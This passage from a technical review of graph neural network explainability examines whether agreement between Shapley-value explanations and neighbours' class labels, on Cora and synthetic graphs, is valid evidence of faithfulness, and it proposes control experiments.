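The base rate on Cora is 85%, so a perfect classifier would beat it by 15 points, and one trained specifically to find same-label pairs beat it by only 8. A Shapley method with 90% precision would look excellent but would be only 5 points better than chance. Chen, Huang and colleagues make the same comparison in their theory, where adding edges helps a node only if the classifier's precision exceeds that node's existing proportion of positive neighbours.

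### Attention weights and label agreement

The published work closest to the label test concerns attention weights. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, compared these weights with an ideal distribution that divides all the weight equally among the target and the neighbours that share its true label. They reason that the vectors of connected nodes become more alike as layers are added, so a deep network needs to ignore neighbours from other classes to keep the classes apart. This argument is about what a good model should do, and a trained model may do something else.

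They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_j \alpha_{kj}\ln\frac{\alpha_{kj}}{\ell_{kj}},$$

where $\alpha_{kj}$ is the attention that node $k$ gives to node $j$ and $\ell_{kj}$ is the ideal weight. As written, it is infinite if any neighbour has a different label, because attention weights are never exactly 0. The calculation presumably replaced the zeros in $\ell_{kj}$ with a small positive number.

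On Cora and the other citation networks, the original form of graph attention had about the same mismatch as uniform attention, which gives every neighbour equal weight. A dot-product form tended to do worse in the last layer. Kim and Oh conclude that the original form learns label agreement better. However, a model can match the uniform baseline without learning anything about labels. Uniform attention fits the ideal distribution perfectly when all of a node's neighbours share its label.

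### Labels inside Zorro's explanations

Funke and colleagues used Zorro, which is not a Shapley method, to explain the predictions of four GNNs on PubMed. For each target node, they calculated the proportion of nodes in the explanation that share its label. They call this proportion "true homophily" when they compare true labels and "predicted homophily" when they compare the model's predictions. They describe three patterns that involve mistakes by the model.

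| What the model got wrong | True homophily | Predicted homophily | Precision in the label test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, but not in the same way as the explanation nodes | High | Low | Low |
| The target and the explanation nodes, all given the same wrong class | High | High | Low |
| The explanation nodes, but not the target | Low | High | Low |

The last column follows from the definitions. In the first two patterns, the explanation nodes share the target's true label, but the model predicted a different class for the target. In the third, the model predicted the target's class correctly, but most of the explanation nodes have true labels other than the target's.

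All of these explanations would therefore do badly on the label test. Yet for each of them, the model's prediction stayed the same in at least 85% of random replacements of everything else. If the neighbours' predicted labels were the reference, precision would be high in the second and third patterns but not in the first.

Funke and colleagues suggest that the first pattern can arise when a node's features point to a different class from its neighbourhood. They found the second in two of the four models, GIN and APPNP. The third was less common in APPNP than in the GCN. Their density plots do not include counts, so the overall frequency of each pattern is unclear. They also do not compare the homophily of the explanations with that of the surrounding graph, which is needed to tell whether Zorro favours same-class nodes.

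### Edges with negative scores

For Shapley values, the closest evidence comes from edges with negative scores. If the signed label test generally holds, most of these edges should come from neighbours of other classes. When Akkas and Azad deleted such edges on Cora, the model's confidence rose for every paper they plotted. This confirms that the scores have the right sign as a group, but it does not show which classes the neighbours belonged to. If any of the plotted papers were misclassified, the model became more confident in the wrong class.

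A figure in the *GNNShap* paper shows the explanation for one Cora paper, with nodes coloured by class and edges by the sign of their score. A reader could use it to run the signed label test by eye, but the caption states that both red and blue edges reduce the predicted probability. A similar figure in the later paper on sparsification uses red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. Neither paper counts how often sign and class agree.

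The sparsification experiments described earlier use the targets' true labels, because they measure test accuracy. A graph attention network kept its original accuracy after losing 80% of the edges on PubMed and 55% on a co-authorship network. But with a GCN on CiteSeer, Shapley scores did no better than the other explainers. Akkas and Azad attribute this to the model's lower accuracy, and warn that explanations of a poor model can mislead because they are based on wrong predictions.

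We would expect these results if low-scoring edges came mainly from neighbours in other classes, but there are other possible explanations. In the running example, deleting $c$ doubles the model's score for class 1. If the target truly belongs to class 1, deleting this neighbour of the same class strengthens a correct prediction.

### When neighbours have no labels

On some graphs, the direct neighbours have no labels to compare. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* links each transaction to the accounts, users and countries involved, but only transactions have a fraud label. The label test would have to use other transactions two steps away, and only about 2% of all transactions are fraudulent. Unless fraud clusters around the same accounts, the base rate for a flagged transaction would be very low.

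The dissertation instead compares its explanations with a known pattern of fraud, in which a criminal takes over an account and quickly moves money out of it. For one flagged withdrawal, the edge to the client had the largest absolute Shapley value. That client had just made several quick payments to accounts in places such as Gabon and the Northern Mariana Islands. An investigator could find this convincing, but the comparison rests on a few selected cases and has no random baseline.

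## When agreement with labels is evidence about the model

An ordinary GNN doesn't receive the labels of a node's neighbours as input, so a test based on those labels needs an argument that connects them to the model.

1. A good classifier should rely on neighbours from the class it predicts.
2. This GNN is a good classifier, so it relies on them.
3. A faithful explanation of this GNN therefore selects them.
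4. So if an explanation selects them, it is faithful.

### What the label test has in its favour

Once the scores exist, the label test takes little compute because it only compares two lists of nodes, whereas a fidelity test has to run the GNN again on every altered graph. The label test also leaves the graph intact, so a poor result can't be caused by altering the input until it no longer resembles the training data. And because the test doesn't use coalition values, it gives Shapley methods no built-in advantage.

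Agreement with labels may also expose mistakes that fidelity misses. Jena and colleagues argue that fidelity can stay high when an explainer picks the wrong nodes, while overlap with a known answer falls. In their Bridge dataset, each graph is a pair of rings. An edge joins the two rings in half of the 60 training graphs, and the GNN has to detect it. On 20 test graphs of eight nodes, exact Shapley values and SubgraphX always found the two nodes at the ends of the bridge, for a Jaccard overlap of 1. GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.07 and PGExplainer's was 0. Two nodes picked at random would average 0.18.

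The known answer is unusually good here. Only the bridge separates the two classes, and its ends are the only nodes with three neighbours, so the output of any GNN that can tell the classes apart must depend on the bridge in some way. However, all 20 test graphs contain a bridge, so a GNN that always predicted "bridge" would classify every one correctly, and any two nodes would preserve its prediction. The exact Shapley values make this unlikely, because a constant output would give every node a score of 0.

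Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) provide broader support in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They measured whether explanations were necessary and sufficient for a GNN's predictions, and report that the results correlate with agreement with known explanations, such as nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitrogen group that makes a molecule mutagenic. This correlation should appear wherever the GNN has learned the known pattern. It doesn't show that a GNN on a citation network has learned to rely on neighbours that share a subject.

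The label test can also catch coding errors. If a bug reversed the sign of every Shapley value, the explanation sets would favour neighbours that opposed the prediction, and on a homophilous graph precision would probably fall below the base rate for many targets. That would be a good reason to check the code before looking for a deeper cause.

### Several answers can fit the same labels

On a homophilous graph, a good classifier will usually benefit from same-class neighbours. But on the blue-and-orange graph, a GNN classifies every node correctly from neighbours of the other class. Even on Cora, the labels don't determine which same-class neighbours a good classifier should use. If a paper cites four genetic-algorithms papers and any one of them is enough to identify its subject, a GNN could rely on one, two or all four and be equally accurate.

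The synthetic graphs with five-node houses, each a square with a triangle on top, have the same problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the triangle or the square can also be enough for the prediction, so the whole house is not the best reference. If a GNN uses only the triangle, a perfectly faithful explanation contains three of the five reference nodes, and its Jaccard overlap is 0.6. If the GNN uses only the square, the overlap is 0.8. An explainer could raise either figure to 1 by adding the remaining house nodes, which the GNN does not use.

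Agarwal and colleagues accept several references and report the highest overlap, which removes this penalty but creates another error. If the triangle, the square and the house all count as correct, an explainer that returns the square gets the maximum score even when the GNN uses the triangle. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* addresses this by searching for the pattern that the particular GNN uses. This gives a much better reference, but the search has to probe the GNN, so the test requires more computation and is no longer independent of the model's behaviour.

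### An accurate model may rely on something else

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues examined when a known explanation is a poor standard for judging an explainer. Agarwal and colleagues draw on that paper to describe three such situations:

- Several patterns in the data lead to the same label, and the GNN uses only one of them, or something different again.
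- The GNN is a weak predictor and has not learned the pattern that produced the labels.
- A trivial method, such as choosing random nodes or edges, recovers the reference.

Treating same-class neighbours as the correct explanation on Cora has all three problems. Most papers have several such neighbours, so a model can reach the same label in many ways. The standard GCN misclassifies nearly a fifth of the test papers. More than 80% of edges join papers with the same label, so neighbours chosen at random already score very well.

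Agarwal and colleagues designed a graph generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid these problems. It builds a graph from many small pieces, each containing a pattern such as a house. A node's label depends on how many of these patterns include at least one of its direct neighbours. The reference is the set of pattern nodes within the GNN's reach.

This gives much better control over the labels than a citation network, but it can't guarantee what a trained GNN will use. The reference also seems too broadly defined. A three-layer GNN reaches nodes three steps away, so the reference can include a house that touches none of the target's direct neighbours and doesn't affect its label. An explainer that correctly left out this house would get a lower score.

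One might hope that high accuracy is enough to show that a GNN uses the intended pattern. Papillon and Miolane (2026), in *TopoSHAP*, provide a way to check. Their method explains networks that pass messages between the atoms, bonds and rings of a molecule. It starts with all of these parts and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the output least, until the remaining set $\hat S$ is as large as the annotated pattern $S_{\text{ref}}$. The alignment gap is then

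$$\Delta = v(\hat S)-v(S_{\text{ref}}).$$

A positive gap means the network's output is higher for some other set of the same size than for the supposedly correct set. In the running example, the true labels give the reference set $\{a,c\}$. Starting from all three neighbours, the procedure removes $c$, which leaves $\{a,b\}$ and raises the score from 1 to 2. The gap is $v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a,c\})=2-0=2$.

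Papillon and Miolane trained networks on four molecular datasets with two ways of describing rings. The standard version sums the features of a ring's atoms, and the other gives every ring the same constant features.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Positive gaps, standard | Accuracy, constant | Positive gaps, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 92.8% | 97% | 94.2% | 74% |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 93.6% | 94% | 94.7% | 93% |
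| Mutagenicity | 96.9% | 100% | 97.6% | 97% |
| Alkane-carbonyl | 97.1% | 99% | 96.7% | 99% |

The networks were accurate, yet in most molecules another set of parts produced a higher output than the annotated pattern. The networks may still have used the pattern, because the procedure searches for sets with a high output, and swapping a single atom can be enough to exceed the output of the annotated pattern. On Benzene with constant ring features, 74% of the gaps were positive, but the sets it found still had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73 with the annotated atoms. The procedure also relies on incomplete molecules, where the networks' output may be unusual.

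The difference between the two Benzene networks is more informative. With standard features, average overlap was only 0.51. Papillon and Miolane suggest that the ring's features kept information about its atoms, so the network did not need some of the edges. Overlap varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.11, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if their explanation is right, two networks can learn the same labels about equally well and still rely on different parts of the molecule.

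### A model that learned the wrong pattern

In one node classification study, the true labels were a misleading guide to what a GNN had learned. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains whole classes instead of single predictions. Its method picks representative nodes and has a language model write rules that reproduce the GNN's predictions for similar nodes. The language model writes each rule from the nodes' features and the classes the GNN predicts for surrounding nodes.

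Questions is a network of 48,921 users whom the GNN had to classify as active or inactive. According to the true labels, both active and inactive users connect mostly to active users. The method's rule for inactive users looked wrong because it described them as connecting to one another, yet the method's rules matched the GNN's predictions on 92% of test nodes.

Armgaan and colleagues then drew the neighbourhoods of inactive users, once with true labels and once with predicted ones. The GNN had classified the neighbours as inactive too. It had apparently learned that linked users belong to the same class, which is true of active users but not of inactive ones. The researchers link this mistake to the GNN's low precision for the inactive class, 0.68.

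If the GNN called a user inactive by relying on active neighbours that it mistook for inactive ones, a faithful explanation would select those neighbours. The label test would reject that explanation. The reference set for such a user contains only neighbours who are truly inactive, and there are few of them, so the explanation's precision would be near 0.

The evidence for how the GNN makes its predictions is weaker than the evidence against using the true labels as a reference. The neighbours' predicted classes are outputs of the GNN, not inputs it uses to classify the target, so a rule based on those classes can match the GNN's predictions without describing how it makes them. Testing whether the GNN relied on these neighbours would require deleting them or changing their features.

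### Reliance does not guarantee selection

Even if we know that a GNN relies on same-class neighbours, a faithful explanation may leave some of them out. A rule that keeps only positive scores excludes $c$, which belongs to class 1 but lowers the model's score for that class. A fixed threshold can also exclude neighbours that share credit with many others.

A faithful explanation must also include neighbours from other classes if the GNN relies on them. For example, a neighbouring neural-networks paper full of words like "population" and "evolution" can push a GCN towards predicting genetic algorithms. Leaving that paper out of the explanation improves precision but makes the explanation less faithful. The label test is therefore better evidence about the model when the GNN relies almost entirely on same-class neighbours and uses them as support for its prediction.

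### A perfect score without running the model

Even if every faithful explanation agreed with the labels, unfaithful ones might agree as well. For example, a scorer could give 1 to each neighbour whose true label equals the target's predicted class and 0 to the rest. In the running example it selects $\{a,c\}$, the set that passes the label test perfectly but does not preserve the prediction. This scorer takes the GNN's prediction as input, but it never runs the GNN or uses its weights.

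The same scorer gets a perfect result for very different models. Suppose a second GNN receives the signals 0, 2 and 0 from $a$, $b$ and $c$ instead of 2, 1 and −1. Its score is still 1 and it still predicts class 1, but only $b$ has any effect, so the exact Shapley values are 0, 1 and 0. The label-copying scorer still returns $\{a,c\}$, the two neighbours that have no effect, and gets a perfect result. The correct explanation, $\{b\}$, has a precision of 0.

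How much we learn from agreement depends on how often unfaithful explanations agree too:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{unfaithful})}.$$

Suppose the test checks only whether the top-ranked neighbour belongs to the predicted class, and a faithful explanation passes 95% of the time. Suppose also that an explanation is equally likely to be faithful or to pick a neighbour at random. Passing the test then raises the probability that the explanation is faithful from 50% to 53% on a graph where 85% of neighbours belong to the predicted class, and to 90% on a graph where only 10% do.

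For those figures, we assume that faithful explanations usually agree with the labels, which requires the earlier steps of the argument to hold. We also assume that the alternative is random. If we suspect that an explainer favours neighbours that resemble the target, agreement is much weaker evidence, because on a homophilous graph such neighbours usually have the same label as the target.

An explainer can favour nearby nodes by accident. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* gives an example from an older kind of model that adds up node contributions, weighted by distance. One node contributes 1, another contributes 0, and the weight between them is 0.5. The model's own importance score for the second node is 0.5, because the score includes credit from nearby nodes. On a homophilous graph, this extra credit would often go to a node of the same class,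 which would raise the explainer's score on the label test.

### Predicted labels beside true ones

A simple improvement is to run the label test twice, once with the true labels and once with the classes the GNN predicts for the neighbours. If the GNN in the running example classifies $a$ and $b$ as 1 and $c$ as 0, the reference set in the second run is $\{a,b\}$, the same set that the Shapley values select.

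| Explanation | Set | Precision, true labels | Precision, predicted labels | Prediction with only this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, threshold 0.25 | $\{a,b\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | Class 1 |
| Copy of true labels | $\{a,c\}$ | 1 | 1/2 | Class 0 |
| Copy of predicted labels | $\{a,b\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | Class 1 |

Recall equals precision in every row. The Shapley values and the GNN are unchanged, so the increase from 1/2 to 1 comes entirely from the choice of reference.

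Predicted labels are more closely tied to the model than true labels are, because the GNN computes them with the same weights it uses for the target. A neighbour that the GNN classifies as a genetic-algorithms paper because of its words will often push the target towards that class too. If agreement is low with true labels but high with predicted labels, the GNN has probably misclassified some of the neighbours it relies on, as in two of the patterns that Funke and colleagues found on PubMed. The reverse result suggests that the explanation may reflect the data instead of the GNN.

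However, a scorer can copy predicted labels as easily as true ones. If the second GNN, in which only $b$ matters, also classifies $a$ as 1, a scorer that copies its predictions selects $\{a,b\}$ and gets a perfect result, although $a$ has no effect on the target. A neighbour's predicted class can also depend on nodes too far away to affect the target's prediction, such as nodes three steps from the target in a two-layer GNN. On the blue-and-orange graph, the reference set stays empty whether the labels are true or predicted.

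### Repeating the test on an untrained model

If agreement reflects what a GNN has learned, it should fall when we replace the trained weights with random ones. Funke and colleagues ran a similar test on the synthetic graph with houses. They saved the GCN at six points during training and measured the precision of each explanation, which is the fraction of its nodes that belonged to the house. They then calculated the rank correlation between precision and the GCN's accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that precision always rose with accuracy.

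| Explanation method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 600 | Epoch 2,000 | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.73 |
| Zorro, looser setting | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
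| Zorro, stricter setting | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

At epoch 1, gradients already identified most of the house, even though the weights were still essentially random. GNNExplainer agreed less with the reference as the GCN improved. Funke and colleagues conclude that a better GNN does not necessarily lead to better explanations.

Given these results, 0.94 can't be used as evidence that the GCN had learned to recognise houses. The gradients may still have been faithful. An untrained GCN also depends on the nodes near its target, and most of the house is nearby, so the same explanation could be faithful to the GCN both before and after training.

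Zorro's precision was already at least 0.90 at epoch 200, when the GCN still could not tell the houses from the rest of the graph, so its agreement with the house also came before the GCN had learned the distinction. Zorro appears to pass this control only because its precision starts at 0. This is probably because the untrained GCN predicted the same class whatever its input, so Zorro needed no nodes to preserve the prediction, and an empty set counts as a precision of 0.

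In the control for neighbour labels, a GNN with random weights will often predict a different class for the target, which changes the reference set. To isolate the effect of the weights, one should keep the original reference set, compute new Shapley values for the originally predicted class, and repeat this with several sets of random weights. If agreement is about as high as before, it comes from the graph, the features or the explainer. A GNN trained on shuffled labels would make a harder comparison, because it has learned something other than the real classes.

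### Using a label-only explanation as a baseline

The label-copying scorer always scores perfectly on the label test, so it is more useful as a baseline in a fidelity test. We can copy the labels to get one explanation set, select another set of the same size with Shapley values, and see which better preserves the GNN's prediction.

If the two sets do equally well over many targets, relying on labels may be a reasonable shortcut for that GNN and graph. In the running example, the prediction stays class 1 with $\{a,b\}$ but changes to class 0 with $\{a,c\}$, so the labels are a poor reference, and differing from them is no reason to score the Shapley values lower. Fidelity also has weaknesses, so a small difference between the sets would not be conclusive.

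### Targets for which labels and model disagree

On a homophilous graph, an explainer that follows the data and one that follows the model often select the same neighbours. On a heterophilous graph, they can select different ones. Take a blue node with four orange neighbours and one blue neighbour, where orange nodes have the feature 1 and blue nodes have the feature 0. Suppose the GNN's score for blue is the average feature of the node's neighbours, or 0 if there are none, and the GNN predicts blue if the score is above 0.5. The score is 0.8, so the GNN correctly predicts blue.

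If absent neighbours are deleted, each orange neighbour has a Shapley value of 0.26 and the blue one has −0.26. Under the signed label test, the correct sign is the opposite one for all five, so the exact Shapley values fail on every neighbour while an explainer that favours same-class neighbours passes on all of them. Anyone who ran the test on such a graph would discover the difference if they also deleted the blue neighbour and saw the score rise to 1.

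Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers on homophilous and heterophilous versions of their synthetic graph. Explanations were 56% more faithful on the homophilous version, as measured by how little the GNN's output changed when only the selected features kept their values. This suggests that good results on graphs like Cora may not carry over to others. But ShapeGGen controls homophily through features unrelated to the labels, so the experiment varied how similar neighbours' features were, and neighbours with similar features need not belong to the same class.

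Misclassified targets allow a similar test without a new graph. Suppose a genetic-algorithms paper has four neighbours on its own subject and one on neural networks, and the GNN assigns it to neural networks. An explainer that follows the data will tend to select the four genetic-algorithms papers. If the neural-networks paper caused the mistake, a faithful explanation should select that one. A random choice has only a 20% chance of finding it, so agreement with the predicted class is much stronger evidence here than for a typical correct prediction.

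Disagreement is harder to interpret because the mistake could also come from the target's own words. Deleting the neural-networks paper and checking whether the prediction changes helps identify the source. Results for correct and incorrect predictions should also be reported separately, because the correct ones would otherwise dominate the average.

### Models that depend on known neighbours

The most direct control is a model for which we already know the right explanation. For example, one could add a marker word to randomly chosen papers in Cora and write a GNN by hand that predicts class 1 if at least one neighbour contains the word. The true labels stay the same but are unrelated to what the model uses. A faithful explainer should find the marked neighbours, while one that follows labels should do no better than chance.

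We write the weights by hand because a GNN trained on this task might learn a substitute for the marker, and we would again have to find out what it had learned. Even with known weights, marked neighbours would share the credit, as in the earlier "evolution" example, so a low score for one of them would not mean that the explainer had missed it.

Models that are transparent by design offer a less artificial version. The network in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, called AMIGA, computes a graph's score as a constant plus one contribution from each node,

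$$s(G)=\beta_0+\sum_{v}z_v.$$

After the model was trained on labels alone, its contributions identified the known patterns in two synthetic datasets with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. The model makes predictions about whole graphs, but the same principle could apply to a target's neighbours. The reference would then be the contributions $z_v$ that the model actually added up, and it would not depend on the labels.

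If deleting a node removed its own contribution and left the others unchanged, its Shapley value would be $z_v$. In AMIGA, however, a node's contribution depends partly on which small patterns it belongs to, such as triangles, so deleting one corner of a triangle changes the contributions of the other two. The paper warns against reading its explanations as the effects of deleting a pattern, and a Shapley method based on deletion could disagree with those explanations without being wrong. To avoid this problem, a test should use a model in which each neighbour's contribution depends only on its own features.
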